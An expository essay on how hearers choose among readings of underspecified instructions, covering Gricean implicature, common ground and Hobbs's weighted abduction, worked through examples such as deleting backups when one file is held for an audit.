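# Choosing a reading of an underspecified instruction when the simplest one conflicts with context

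## What an underspecified instruction leaves open

An underspecified instruction leaves open something that the hearer must settle before acting. Most everyday instructions are like this. A request to tidy a room does not specify where each thing belongs, so the person tidying decides, usually without noticing. Each complete way of filling in what an instruction leaves open is a reading of it. How hearers arrive at one reading rather than another is a central question of pragmatics, the branch of linguistics and philosophy that studies what context adds to meaning. It is also a practical question for people who build programs that take instructions in plain language, including the language models behind chat assistants.

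Speakers often have good reason to leave things out. In *Position*, a paper on requests to AI systems, Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026) argue that much of natural language's efficiency comes from such omissions, because the speaker and hearer have the same question in mind and the speaker can skip whatever is irrelevant to it. When the simplest reading of the words conflicts with something both parties know, the hearer has to give up that reading, conclude that what they both knew no longer holds, or ask the speaker.

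### Ambiguity, vagueness and missing detail

"Photograph the crane at the harbour" is ambiguous because "crane" can mean a bird or a machine, and the hearer must pick one. The philosopher Paul Grice discussed a similar case in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). He pointed out that someone who knows English but not the circumstances cannot fully identify what a speaker has said with "He is in the grip of a vice". They would also need to know who "he" is, when the speaker spoke, and whether the vice is a bad habit or a tool. The hearer therefore needs context to work out the literal content, even before considering what the speaker might be hinting at.

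"Pick the ripe tomatoes" is vague. "Ripe" has a single meaning here but no sharp boundary, so the hearer must decide whether to pick the orange ones. Imprecision is closely related. "At 3 o'clock" allows a few minutes either way, as Wagner and colleagues note, and adding "exactly" removes most of that leeway.

The words in "Book me a train to Leeds on Friday" are clear, but the speaker hasn't given an hour, class or price. People can leave out such details for different reasons. Wagner and colleagues distinguish a speaker who has a definite outcome in mind and relies on the hearer to know it from one who discovers a preference only on seeing the result. A speaker may also delegate the choice without being willing to accept every option. Other speakers do not care which option is chosen. A surprising choice is harmless for them, but it is a failure of communication in the other three cases.

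The same authors put this formally. Let *M* be the set of possible outcomes, C_exp the constraints that the words state, and C_imp the constraints that the speaker intends without stating them. Each constraint *c* is a test that gives 1 if an outcome *y* passes and 0 if it fails. The acceptable outcomes are then

{ *y* ∈ *M* : *c*(*y*) = 1 for every *c* in C_exp ∪ C_imp }.

If the traveller has a meeting in Leeds at ten, a ticket that gets her there at eleven meets every condition in C_exp but is still wrong. A reading is largely a guess at C_imp. The formula includes no method for making that guess, so the hearer has to rely on whatever they already have in common with the speaker.

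### What speaker and hearer take for granted

For information to be common ground between two people, both must know it and each must be able to count on the other knowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) illustrates this with an example. Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, and separately sends Barney the same message. Both men now know about her visit, but neither can count on the other knowing. If she had sent one email to both, each could have relied on the other knowing, and her visit would have been common ground between them.

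The standard definition of common ground comes from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's *Common Ground* (2002). A proposition is common ground in a group if all members accept it for the purpose of the conversation, all believe that all accept it, all believe that all believe that all accept it, and so on. To accept a proposition is to treat it as true for some reason, and belief is only the simplest such reason. In Stalnaker's example, Alice remarks at a cocktail party that the man drinking a martini is a philosopher. Bob knows that the man's glass holds Perrier. He may correct her, or he may let it pass because the drink is beside the point. If he lets it pass, both treat it as true that the man is drinking a martini, though Bob knows he isn't.

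Some object to the "and so on" because it seems to require infinitely many beliefs of anyone who has a conversation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some theorists stop after three levels. This seems to matter little for instructions, since the hearer only needs both parties to accept the fact and to be able to rely on each other's accepting it. Another objection is more relevant to instructions. Commands don't describe anything, so they have no obvious place in common ground if it is just a set of propositions about the world. One proposal is to add a "to-do list" to which each command contributes an item. The encyclopedia entry describes such additions as ad hoc, but the list is an adequate picture of what an instruction does.

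A presupposition is what an utterance takes for granted rather than asserts. In an example from von Fintel (2006), *What is Presupposition Accommodation, Again?*, "It was Margaret who broke the keyboard" presupposes that someone broke the keyboard and asserts that Margaret did. Requests carry presuppositions too. *Accommodating Presuppositions* (García-Carpintero, 2014) discusses a speaker who asks someone going into the bedroom to bring back "the big bag of potato chips that I left on the bed". The request presupposes that there is exactly one such bag, which the hearer may not have known. The hearer adds the bag to the common ground without objecting and fetches it. Philosophers call this adjustment accommodation.

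Speakers can also be wrong about what is common ground. On Stalnaker's account, a speaker presupposes whatever she believes to be common ground, so two people can presuppose different things without either noticing. He calls such a context defective. An order given in a defective context is easy to misread, because the hearer will fill its gaps using different background assumptions from those the speaker relied on.

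*Abduction in Natural Language Understanding*, by the computer scientist Jerry Hobbs, describes how a program could separate old information from new. Hobbs proposes that hearers try to prove the content of a sentence from beliefs they share with the speaker. Whatever they can prove is old information, and whatever they have to assume to finish the proof is new. For example, if someone tells a colleague "The Boston office called", and both know that their firm has an office in Boston, the colleague can prove that the office exists and is linked to Boston. The colleague can't prove that anyone called and has to assume it, so the call is the new information.

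### Working out what the speaker meant

Speakers regularly mean more than their words express. In a well-known example from Grice, A stands beside a car and tells B that he is out of petrol, and B replies that there is a garage round the corner. B doesn't say that the garage is open. But Grice held that conversation is cooperative and that people expect relevant contributions, and B's remark would be irrelevant if B thought the garage was shut. A therefore concludes that, as far as B knows, the garage may well be open and have petrol to sell. Grice called what B conveys a conversational implicature. A's conclusion can be called, more plainly, a contextual inference, meaning a conclusion about what the speaker means that goes beyond the literal words and that the speaker can withdraw.

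One way to test whether words only suggest a conclusion is to see whether the speaker can withdraw it without contradiction. B can do so by adding that the garage is closed at this hour. In *Conversational Implicatures (and How to Spot Them)*, Blome-Tillmann contrasts this with saying that someone assassinated the prime minister today "but she is not dead", which is a contradiction. Grice's second version of the test is to look for a situation in which the same words would not suggest the conclusion at all. A tourist admiring the local architecture who hears about the garage will conclude nothing about petrol. The tests have harmless exceptions. When asked whether they drove anywhere yesterday, someone might answer "I drove to Ithaca". This both conveys and entails that they drove somewhere, so they can't withdraw that conclusion.

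Hobbs distinguishes two accounts of an utterance that a hearer may look for. An informational account explains why the content of the utterance would be true, and for B's remark it requires only a garage round the corner. An intentional account explains why the speaker produced the utterance, so the hearer has to connect the garage with a stranded driver. The intentional account contains the informational one, because the speaker ordinarily wants the hearer to take in that content.

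Both kinds of explanation rest on what the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce named abduction, the inference from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. Deduction infers *Q* from *P* and "if *P* then *Q*", whereas abduction infers *P* from *Q* and "if *P* then *Q*", which is invalid as a proof. Peirce knew this, and his formulation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* reproduces, draws only a tentative conclusion. If we observe a surprising fact *C*, and *C* would be "a matter of course" if *A* were true, then there is "reason to suspect" that *A* is true.

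A reason to suspect that *A* is true is much weaker than a reason to believe it, and the schema has no step that compares *A* with its rivals. Only later did "abduction" come to mean accepting the best available explanation. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1958 that infinitely many hypotheses may account for the same facts, so it can hardly be enough that a hypothesis accounts for them. Perhaps few of those hypotheses explain the facts satisfactorily, but even a few are too many for a hearer who must choose one action. Peirce's own answer, in a remark that Hobbs quotes, was that the choice among hypotheses is "purely a question of economy". To use that as a decision procedure, the hearer would still need to know what to economise on.

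### Three senses of "cheapest"

In work on interpretation, the minimal reading is sometimes the one that needs the fewest assumptions beyond the common ground, and sometimes the one that takes the hearer the least mental effort to reach. In ordinary life, it can also mean the reading that gives the person following the instruction the least to do. A reading that isn't minimal by one of these measures may be minimal by another.

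All three differ in this constructed case. One colleague says to another, "Print the report for the meeting." Both know that the meeting is about the April report, that eight people will attend and that everyone gets a paper copy. The listener happens to have the March report open on screen.

Printing eight copies of the April report is the reading that needs the fewest assumptions, because everything in it follows from what the two already accept. The reading that takes the least effort to reach is probably eight copies of the March report, since that report is in front of the hearer and requires no thought about the agenda, but it makes sense only if we also assume that the meeting will go back to March. Printing one copy of the April report takes the least action, but it also adds an assumption, that seven people will do without paper.

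The first two measures are easily confused because the reading that fits what everyone knows is often also the first to come to mind. But counting assumptions is part of reconstructing good reasoning, while effort is part of what happens in someone's head. Blome-Tillmann makes the corresponding point about Grice, who claimed that hearers could work out a contextual inference step by step, not that they actually do. Effort can still be evidence about meaning. Grice considers the British general who captured Sind and sent home the single word "Peccavi", Latin for "I have sinned". He observes that it would be pointless to make readers work out the second meaning, "I have Sind", if it contributed nothing to the message. Relevance theory, the rival account by Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson, gives effort a much larger role. Some theories of abduction give each assumption its own weight instead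 of merely counting assumptions.

How little action a reading requires is a different sort of measure. The effort needed to carry out an order is almost no evidence of what the speaker wanted. There can be excellent reasons to do little when unsure, but they are reasons of caution, not evidence about meaning. A hearer who confuses the two will, for example, give eight people one copy to share.

### The backups

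Suppose a system holds four monthly backups, for January, February, March and April. The user and the hearer, who may be a colleague or a program, have agreed that the January backup must be kept for an audit. The user then says, "Delete the old backups."

"Old" is vague. To keep the example to one difficulty, we take it to mean every backup except the latest, so the April backup is safe under any of the three remaining readings.

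| Reading | Deletes | Keeps | The agreement about January |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | January, February, March | April | Still stands, and the deletion breaks it |
| B | February, March | January, April | Still stands, and the hearer respects it |
| C | January, February, March | April | No longer stands: the hearer supposes that the user has lifted the hold |

A and C call for the same deletions and differ only in what the hearer believes about the audit, so nobody could tell from inspecting the disk afterwards which one the hearer had adopted. The deletions B calls for differ from these by one file.

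The exception for January in reading B is inferred from context, and it passes the test of withdrawal because "Delete the old backups, January too" is a consistent order. Reading C keeps the widest meaning of the words and changes the common ground instead. Reading A neither makes an exception nor changes the common ground, so it is hard to see why a user who remembers the agreement would want it. A user who has forgotten the agreement may want reading A, but the context is then defective because the hearer presupposes a hold on January and the user does not.

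Peirce's schema shows how little the hearer has to go on. The surprising fact is that a user who agreed to keep the January backups has asked for the old backups to be deleted and made no exception. That would be a matter of course if the user thought the exception too obvious to mention, if the hold had ended, or if the user had forgotten the hold. The hearer has reason to suspect each of these.

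Different measures of simplicity also favor different readings. B requires the fewest actions, with two deletions rather than three. A plausibly takes the least mental effort, since a hearer can reach it from the dates on the files without recalling the audit. A also needs no assumptions if the hearer considers only the words and the files. But if the hearer must also explain the agreement, A needs at least one assumption, such as that the user has forgotten it.

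The hearer can also ask a clarification question, such as "January as well?", to find out which reading the speaker meant. Or the hearer can act on one reading and tell the speaker what they assumed, as in "I've deleted February and March and kept January for the audit."

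## Pricing each reading by the assumptions it needs

Peirce thought that choosing among hypotheses was a question of economy, so a hearer who follows him needs a way to measure it. In *Interpretation as Abduction*, Hobbs, Stickel and colleagues (1988) proposed a measure that a computer could apply. Their method, usually called weighted abduction, assigns each assumption a numerical cost and treats the reading with the lowest total as the best. They built it into TACITUS, a program at the research institute SRI International that interpreted reports of machinery breakdowns.

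### Proving what is shared and paying for the rest

One of those reports contained the sentence "Disengaged compressor after lube-oil alarm." TACITUS first translates the sentence into its logical form, a list of statements about things not yet identified. The list includes the statements that something is a compressor, that somebody disengaged something, that something is an alarm and that something is lube oil. The program then adds the connections that the wording requires. "After" requires an event, and an alarm is a device, so there must be an event connected with the alarm, presumably its going off. "Lube-oil alarm" puts two nouns side by side, so there must be a relation between the oil and the alarm.

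Next, the program tries to prove each item on the list from its knowledge base, which stands in for what the writer and reader both know. If the knowledge base includes a particular starting air compressor and the general fact that starting air compressors are compressors, the program can prove that there is a compressor, and the proof also identifies which one the writer meant. When two items could describe the same thing, the program merges them. It then assumes whatever is still unproved and adds up the penalties for those assumptions.

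Hobbs and colleagues suggested the following prices as an illustration, and said that the real ones would have to come from experiment.

| What the hearer has to assume | Price |
|---|---|
| The thing an indefinite phrase introduces ("a compressor") | $1 |
| What a verb or other non-noun expresses ("disengaged") | $3 |
| The thing a bare noun refers to ("compressor") | $5 |
| The thing a definite phrase refers to ("the compressor") | $10 |
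| That something is of the kind another word requires ("after" needs an event) | $10 |
| An unexplained link, such as the one between the nouns in "lube-oil alarm" | $20 |

Assuming old information carries a larger penalty than assuming new information because the speaker expects the hearer to have the old information already. Someone who says "the compressor" expects the hearer to know which one. A hearer who merely assumes that there is one hasn't connected the sentence with anything the two of them share. A verb usually conveys new information, which the hearer couldn't have proved anyway, so assuming it carries a small penalty. Assuming an unexplained link carries the largest penalty because it leaves the problem unsolved.

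*Implementing Weighted Abduction in Markov Logic* (Blythe, Hobbs and colleagues, 2011) illustrates why the difference in cost matters. "The smart man is tall" and "The tall man is smart" have the same logical form, in which somebody is smart, tall and a man. Suppose the hearer knows that John is educated, that Bill is big, that educated people are smart and that big people are tall. At the 1988 costs, taking the first sentence to be about John costs $3, since the hearer can prove that John is smart and only has to assume that he is tall. Taking it to be about Bill costs $10, because the hearer has to assume that Bill is smart, which is the property meant to identify him. If both assumptions cost the same, the two readings would tie.

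A single word can also carry both old and new information. Hobbs and colleagues discuss an example in which John walks into a room and "the chandelier" shines brightly, though nobody has mentioned a chandelier. If the hearer knows that rooms have lights and that a chandelier is a light with many fixtures, they can prove from the mention of a room that there is a light, and have to assume only that it has many fixtures.

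Interpreting an order such as "Delete the old backups" takes more than working out what "the old backups" refers to. The hearer knows all four files, so can do that without assuming anything, and reading A, which deletes January too, would need no assumptions if there were nothing else to explain. Hobbs and colleagues met a similar difficulty with "It's cold in here", said to get someone to close the window. They suggested that the hearer looks for the interpretation that requires the least to be assumed while being coherent with the speaker's interests. On that view, the hearer must also explain why someone who agreed to keep the January backup would give this order, and every reading needs an assumption to explain it.

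### Passing a price back through a rule

A hearer can often replace one assumption with others that would explain it. Suppose that *P*₁ and *P*₂ together imply *Q*. Weighted abduction gives the two conditions weights *w*₁ and *w*₂. If assuming *Q* costs *c*, then assuming *P*₁ costs *w*₁*c* and assuming *P*₂ costs *w*₂*c*. With *c* at $10 and both weights at 0.6, assuming *Q* costs $10 and assuming both conditions costs $12. Whenever the weights add up to more than 1, assuming *Q* without explaining it costs less than assuming both conditions.

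A hearer should usually assume what a sentence states rather than an explanation for it. Stickel (1991), in *A Prolog-Like Inference System For Computing Minimum-Cost Abductive Explanations In Natural-Language Interpretation*, proposed least specific abduction as the form suited to language. In its strict version, a hearer may assume only what the sentence states. Weights above 1 make this a preference instead of a rule. Stickel's example, "the watch is broken", comes from a paper that O'Rorke (1990) collected in *Working Notes of the 1990 Spring Symposium on Automated Abduction*. A watchmaker wants to know the cause, such as a broken mainspring. Someone who just hears the sentence should conclude only that the watch is broken, because guessing about the mainspring risks error and helps nobody. For diagnosis, the weights should add up to less than 1 to favor assuming the cause over the symptom,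 because assuming that a patient has chest pains doesn't explain them.

Partial evidence can justify a more specific assumption. If the hearer can already prove *P*₁, only *P*₂ has to be assumed, and that costs $6, less than the $10 for assuming *Q*. A condition's weight should depend on how much it contributes to the conclusion. Hobbs and colleagues imagine two doors, one with a car behind it and the other with something that has no top. You may keep whatever is behind the door you choose, provided that it is a convertible. Most people would presumably choose the car, so in a rule for recognising convertibles "is a car" should have a higher weight than "has no top".

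Merging shared assumptions can make the specific explanation cheaper even when the hearer can prove none of it. Suppose a sentence requires both *Q*₁ and *Q*₂, each of which costs $10 to assume. *P*₁ and *P*₂ together imply *Q*₁, *P*₂ and *P*₃ together imply *Q*₂, and every weight is 0.6, so each condition costs $6. Assuming *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ directly costs $20, while assuming *P*₁, *P*₂ and *P*₃ costs $18 because *P*₂ is counted only once.

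- Assuming *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ outright costs $10 + $10 = $20.
- Explaining each of them separately costs 4 × $6 = $24.
- Explaining them together costs 3 × $6 = $18, because the hearer pays for *P*₂ only once.

The method is therefore conservative until one assumption accounts for two parts of the sentence. This happens often because ordinary sentences are repetitive. In "The plain was reduced by erosion to its present level", the words "reduced", "erosion" and "level" all involve position on a vertical scale. By expanding each word into its conditions and merging the ones that match, the program finds that the plain eroded and that "its" refers to the plain, without a separate rule for pronouns.

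Stickel adds a charge for each fact or rule that a proof uses. The total is then

cost of a proof = Σ (prices of the facts and rules used) + Σ (prices of the assumptions made),

and each item counts once however often it appears. Without the first sum, the program might never be able to stop. No general procedure can determine whether a statement has a proof, so a program that could assume *P* for $10 would have to keep looking for a free proof that might not exist. If steps cost something, it can give up on any proof that has already cost $10.

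### "The box is in the pen"

Norvig and Wilensky (1990), in *A Critical Evaluation of Commensurable Abduction Models for Semantic Interpretation*, applied the method to an ambiguous word. In "The box is in the pen", the pen could be a writing implement, a fenced enclosure or, very rarely, a female swan. They priced "the box" and "the pen" at $10 each and "in" at $3. By their rules, something is a pen if it is an enclosure (weight 0.3), is fenced (0.3) and meets other, unlisted conditions (0.3). One thing is in another if the container is an enclosure (0.3) and the contents are inside it (0.6).

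| Part of the sentence | Assumed outright | Read as a fenced enclosure |
|---|---|---|
| "the box" | $10 | $10 |
| "the pen" | $10 | enclosure $3 + fenced $3 + further conditions $3 |
| "in" | $3 | enclosure $0 (already paid for) + inside $1.80 |
| Total | $23 | $20.80 |

Under the same rules, the writing implement costs $21.70, because it has a weight of 0.9 and isn't an enclosure, so it has nothing to share with "in". The fenced enclosure therefore wins by 90 cents. Norvig and Wilensky say that the details are their own, and one differs from the 1988 rules, under which a merged condition takes the smaller of its two prices. "Enclosure" would then cost $0.90 instead of $3, and the fenced enclosure would still win, with a lower total of $18.70.

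The reversed sentence, "The pen is in the box", causes more trouble. Here the box is the enclosure, and all three senses of "pen" cost $20.80. To make the writing implement win, Norvig and Wilensky raise the weights for the fenced enclosure from 0.3 to 0.31 and give the swan an even higher cost. This works, but the weights now have to reflect how common each sense of a word is as well as how much each condition contributes.

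Norvig and Wilensky's main objection is that a single number serves as both the cost of an assumption and the quality of an explanation. In "lube-oil alarm", assuming an unexplained link between the nouns costs $20, as if the link were doubtful. But *some* link almost certainly exists, because the writer put the nouns side by side. The assumption is safe but explains very little, and one number can't represent both facts. They also give the opposite case. If a magician pulls a rabbit out of a hat, real magic would explain it perfectly but is very hard to believe. Sleight of hand is easy to believe but leaves out how the trick worked, so it would satisfy most of the audience but not a rival who wants to steal the trick.

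The same is true of instructions. Someone diagnosing a faulty compressor needs to know that a lube-oil alarm sounds when oil pressure is low, while someone fetching lube-oil alarms from a warehouse only needs to find the right label. How much of a sentence the hearer has to explain depends on the hearer's task, but the 1988 scheme weights assumptions only by how the speaker phrased the sentence.

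Norvig and Wilensky also complain that the method cannot recognise a bad interpretation. In their example, reading "pen" as a fenced enclosure lowers the cost by less than 10 per cent compared with leaving the word uninterpreted. The program accepts the lowest-cost reading however poor it is, and nothing prompts it to look further. Norvig and Wilensky also found that the method lets some contradictions through. It ignores how close the readings are in cost, which could be dangerous for a driver who hears a traffic officer say "don't – stop".

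### When the cheapest proof is the most probable explanation

Deriving the prices from probabilities would give at least one of their two roles a clear meaning. *Probabilistic Semantics for Cost Based Abduction* (Charniak and Shimony, 1990) shows how to do this for a close relative of weighted abduction. An assumption with probability *p* gets the price −log *p*, so more probable assumptions have lower prices. The formula uses a logarithm because the probabilities of independent assumptions multiply, whereas prices add. For example, if two independent assumptions have probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the probability that both hold is 1/16. With logarithms to base 2, their prices are 1 and 3, which add up to 4, the price of 1/16. The combination with the lowest total price is therefore always the most probable one.

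The same two researchers outlined a proof for Bayesian networks in a companion paper, Shimony and Charniak (1990), in *A New Algorithm for Finding MAP Assignments to Belief Networks*. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects, in which each variable has a table of its probabilities given its direct causes. The probability of a complete explanation *A*, which gives every variable a value, is the product of one entry from each table. If each entry has its negative logarithm as its price, then

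cost(*A*) = −Σ log *P*(*v* | direct causes of *v*) = −log *P*(*A*),

where the sum runs over all the variables *v*. The hearer wants the explanation that is most probable given the evidence. That probability is *P*(*A*) divided by the probability of the evidence, for any *A* that fits the evidence, and the divisor is the same for every rival. Minimising the cost therefore maximises the probability of the explanation given the evidence. The search can also continue past the winner and list explanations in order of decreasing probability. A 1994 journal article, *Cost-based abduction and MAP explanation*, extends the result to explanations that include negated statements.

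To illustrate the calculation for the backups with invented numbers, suppose the assumption behind B has a probability of 1/2, the one behind C 1/8 and the one behind A 1/16. Suppose also that a user would be equally likely to give the order in each of the three situations.

| Reading | What the hearer assumes | Probability | Price (base 2) | Share among the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The user has forgotten the hold | 1/16 | 4 | 9% |
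| B | The user thought the exception too obvious to mention | 1/2 | 1 | 73% |
| C | The user has lifted the hold | 1/8 | 3 | 18% |

B is both the cheapest reading and the most probable one.

The equivalence holds only if the network includes every dependence between the variables; otherwise the products will be wrong. An assumption must also have the same cost wherever it occurs. Blythe and colleagues point out that weighted abduction deliberately breaks this condition, since "smart" costs more to assume in "The smart man is tall" than in "The tall man is smart".

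The equivalence also rules out weights that add up to less than 1. If *P*₁ and *P*₂ together imply *Q*, they can't both hold more often than *Q* does, so as negative logarithms their prices can't add up to less than the price of *Q*. Yet in Norvig and Wilensky's example the conditions for a fenced enclosure cost $9, and "pen" costs $10. Taken as probabilities, those prices would make something more likely to be a fenced enclosure of the right kind than to be a pen, although every such enclosure is a pen. The $1 discount rewards the program for deciding what the word means. Norvig and Wilensky recommend weights below 1 for ambiguous words, so that the program always picks a sense, and weights above 1 for vague words such as "he", which may refer to a man or a boy when the hearer seldom needs to settle which. The $18 example is consistent with probability theory. The $20 price for assuming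 *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ outright treats them as independent, but a shared cause makes it more likely that both hold, so we would expect the lower price.

A more important limit for action is that the method selects the most probable *complete* explanation, which isn't always the best guide to a single decision. A and C both delete the January backup, so the chance that the user wants it deleted is their combined 27 per cent. Here that doesn't change which answer is likelier. But if B had 40 per cent and A and C had 30 per cent each, the method would still select B, although there would be a 60 per cent chance that the user wanted January deleted.

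It also has to be clear what the probabilities measure. In the 1990 working notes, Robert Goldman and Eugene Charniak describe a program that builds Bayesian networks for stories such as "Jack got a rope. He killed himself." Norvig and Wilensky tested the approach with a variant in which Jack wants to tie a mattress to the top of his car, also feels like killing himself, and gets some rope. They guess that someone with a mattress to secure gets a rope perhaps half the time, and someone with suicidal feelings perhaps one time in a thousand, which strongly favours the mattress. Yet most of the people they asked found both interpretations and couldn't choose between them. The sample was informal, but it suggests that readers consider why a writer would mention something as well as how often it happens. For the backups, the relevant figure would be how often users who say this want a file under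 hold deleted, which is much more useful than how often people delete January backups in general.

### Where the weights come from

For a long time, the people who wrote the rules also set the weights. Hobbs and colleagues proposed starting from a rough sense of how much each condition contributes, then adjusting the weights against a sample of texts. Stickel regarded setting the costs as part of the programming. He had reservations about choosing explanations by number, but he found the method practical and thought more elaborate schemes might be impossible to carry out.

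Blythe and colleagues wanted weights that a program could learn from data. They translated weighted abduction into Markov logic, which attaches a strength to each logical formula. A situation that violates a formula becomes less probable, and the stronger the formula, the greater the reduction. Suppose that several rules could explain *Q*. Let *P*ᵢ be the probability that rule *i* is the explanation when *Q* is true, and let *P*₀ be the probability that none of them is. The total weight on the conditions of rule *i* is then

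*v*ᵢ = log *P*ᵢ / log *P*₀.

If *P*₀ is 0.1, a rule with a probability of 0.5 gets a weight of about 0.3, so using the rule scores much better than assuming *Q*. A rule with a probability of 0.05 gets a weight of about 1.3, so assuming *Q* scores better. The 1988 distinction between weights below and above 1 now depends on whether a rule is a more likely explanation than no rule at all. The probabilities measure how often a rule would appear in the best interpretations of a body of texts, not how likely events are, which partly answers the objection about Jack's rope.

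Blythe and colleagues treat the prices on the parts of the sentence, such as $10 for a definite phrase, differently. They call them utilities, meaning measures of how much it matters to prove a statement instead of assuming it. This concedes much of Norvig and Wilensky's objection, because probability and importance now have separate numbers, although the program still combines them when it compares proofs. The translation into Markov logic was also awkward, because a penalty on the statement that Bill is smart applies whether the hearer has proved the statement or merely assumed it. To restore the difference, Blythe and colleagues had to add a second version of each statement for things known without any assumption.

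Blythe and colleagues tested their Markov logic version of weighted abduction on fourteen published interpretation problems and reported good results. The knowledge bases contained little beyond the rules needed to solve these problems. The experiment therefore shows that Markov logic can reproduce weighted abduction, but it is much weaker evidence that the method would find the right reading among thousands of irrelevant rules. An experiment with tens of thousands of rules, derived from the lexical database FrameNet, was still under way. Weighted abduction needs a large store of everyday knowledge, which didn't exist in 1988. By 2011, they wrote, FrameNet and another resource, Extended WordNet, had given promising results in drawing inferences from texts and answering questions.

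### The cost of finding the cheapest reading

A larger knowledge base makes it harder to find the lowest-cost proof, because each new rule offers more ways to explain the same sentence. Hobbs and colleagues called deduction explosive and abduction more so, since the program can also assume things at every step. Their most effective remedy was a list of categories that don't overlap. Before they added it, their program TACITUS had found two readings of "There was adequate lube oil", the right one and one in which the oil pressure was lube oil. Ruling out such readings in advance made the program about a hundred times faster, but it could no longer interpret a sentence reporting its own mistake, such as "It then assumed that the pressure was lube oil."

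Charniak and Shimony proved that finding the lowest-cost explanation is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case without becoming impractically slow as problems get larger. Ashraf Abdelbar extended this result in *Approximating cost-based abduction is NP-hard* (2004). Some special cases are easy. If at most one path connects any two variables in a Bayesian network, the time needed to find the single best explanation grows in proportion to the size of the network.

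Most early programs used best-first search, which always extends the partial proof with the lowest cost so far. Husain, in a master's project at Brown University, explained that this was slow because the search counted only the cost a partial proof had already accumulated, without estimating the cost of finishing it. The search could therefore favour a proof that had barely started. Santos recast the task as linear programming, a standard technique for minimising a total subject to constraints. In one of Santos's examples, the possible explanations for a quiet house include a blackout, with a cost of 7, and bad songs, with a cost of 3. Ordinary linear programming occasionally misses the proper solution because it can treat a hypothesis as partly true, when each hypothesis must be either true or false.

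Norvig and Wilensky doubted that hearers should look for the best possible interpretation. A chess player who plays perfectly beats a weak opponent, but a hearer who finds the best possible interpretation has still misunderstood if the speaker meant something else. Speakers and hearers succeed when they interpret things in the same way, so a quick method that both use may serve them better than an exact one that neither can finish in time.

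## Finding out that the cheapest reading does not fit

A hearer who relies on a quick method of interpretation needs a way to tell when it has gone wrong. How easy a reading is to reach doesn't show whether it is right, so the hearer also has to check the easiest reading against what both people know and what the speaker could be trying to achieve.

Hobbs mentions three ways a reading can fail this check. The content may seem untrue, the hearer may obviously believe it already, or the hearer's believing it may run counter to the speaker's goals. Hobbs has statements in mind, but each case has a counterpart among instructions. Deleting the January backup contradicts the agreement to keep it. An order to lock a door adds nothing if both people just saw the hearer lock it. And if a cook says "Watch the soup" and the helper only looks at it while it boils over, the helper has chosen a reading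 that serves no goal the cook could have had.

### A contradiction that stays hidden

Norvig and Wilensky found that the cheapest reading can contain a contradiction that the program never derives. Their example is "Mary said she had killed herself." The program has to account for both Mary's saying something and her killing herself, and it can prove neither. It can complete the interpretation by assuming both, at a cost of $6, based on the 1988 figure of $3 for assuming what a verb expresses.

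But Mary must have been alive to say anything, and dead if what she said was true. To detect this contradiction, the program has to explain the two statements instead of assuming them. The version of the paper that O'Rorke collected gives the weights for doing so.

| Statement | Assumed outright | Explained |
|---|---|---|
| Mary said something | $3 | she was alive $0.30 + further conditions $2.70 |
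| Mary had killed herself | $3 | she was not alive $1.50 + further conditions $1.50 |
| Total | $6 | $6, plus any penalty for the contradiction |

Any penalty makes the explained version score worse than the version that left both statements unexplained. The method cannot then apply the penalty to the unexplained version, so the program scores better when it doesn't search for an explanation.

The example may be slightly unfair to the 1988 system, because in the notation of Hobbs and colleagues, describing an event doesn't commit anyone to its having happened. The event may exist only in somebody's beliefs. Mary could then be a living woman making a false report, and the contradiction arises only if the hearer also assumes that she told the truth. Hearers usually do, so the difficulty remains. Norvig and Wilensky would like the program to consider other explanations, such as that Mary is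 lying, that she is speaking from the afterworld, or that the person reporting her words is lying. It can't consider a lying reporter, because it looks for reasons why the sentence would be true and has no model of the person who uttered it.

Their remedy is to draw the obvious consequences before comparing interpretations. Let *L* be the list of statements in the sentence's logical form. The hearer adds whatever follows directly from them to get a longer list, *L*′, and then looks for the cheapest way to account for all of *L*′. In this case, *L*′ includes both the statement that Mary was alive when she spoke and the statement that she was dead by then, so the cost of every interpretation now includes accounting for the conflict.

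Weighted abduction normally works backwards, from a statement to conditions that would explain it, whereas this remedy works forwards, from a statement to its consequences. The rules are not much of an obstacle, because Hobbs and colleagues had already proposed rewriting rules such as "lube oil is a fluid" to work in both directions. Under the rewritten rule, something is lube oil exactly when it is a fluid and meets certain further conditions, which they left unstated.

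It is harder to know when to stop drawing inferences. Norvig and Wilensky don't want the program to derive everything that follows from a sentence, but they give no test for which consequences are obvious enough to derive. Hobbs and colleagues accepted that abduction should in principle check every assumption for consistency, but no procedure can do this in all cases. Their list of non-overlapping categories, which stopped TACITUS from treating oil pressure as lube oil, wouldn't help with Mary, since the living and the dead are both people. Hobbs later argued that any plausible language of thought must at least let us recognise easy contradictions, such as a cat's being a dog. That is reasonable, but it doesn't specify which contradictions count as easy.

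The contradiction in Reading A of "Delete the old backups" is hidden in the same way. The hearer notices it only after inferring that deleting the old backups will destroy the January file, which the user had agreed to keep for the audit.

To keep reading A, the hearer now has to explain why the user would want this. In the invented figures from the previous section, reading A's score rises from 0 to 4 because the hearer must assume that the user has forgotten the hold. Reading B, which spares January, stays at 1, and reading C, on which the user has lifted the hold, stays at 3. Reading B now has the lowest score.

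A hearer who remembers the agreement would probably draw these inferences at once. But if the only key for opening the January backup were stored in the February one, Reading B would keep the January file and still make it useless for the audit. To notice this, the hearer would have to trace the consequences of deleting the February backup quite far, and few people would call all those consequences obvious.

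Deriving a contradiction also doesn't show which belief is wrong. Hobbs illustrates this with a standard puzzle about Richard Nixon. Quakers are generally pacifists and Republicans generally are not, and Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Both rules allow exceptions, but we can't tell from them which one Nixon is an exception to. The person told to delete the old backups has much the same problem. People who order old backups deleted generally want all of them gone, but people who put a file on hold generally want it kept.

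Boutilier and Becher (1995), in *Abduction as belief revision*, explain why ordinary abduction fails when an observation conflicts with background beliefs. On the usual definition, a hypothesis *H* explains an observation *O*, given background beliefs *T*, if *H* and *T* together entail *O* and *H* is consistent with *T*. If *T* already implies that *O* is false, no hypothesis can qualify, because any *H* that entails *O* together with *T* would contradict *T*. Yet Boutilier and Becher think facts that conflict with our expectations most urgently need explaining. A hearer can explain such a fact only by giving up part of *T*.

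### "Boys will be boys"

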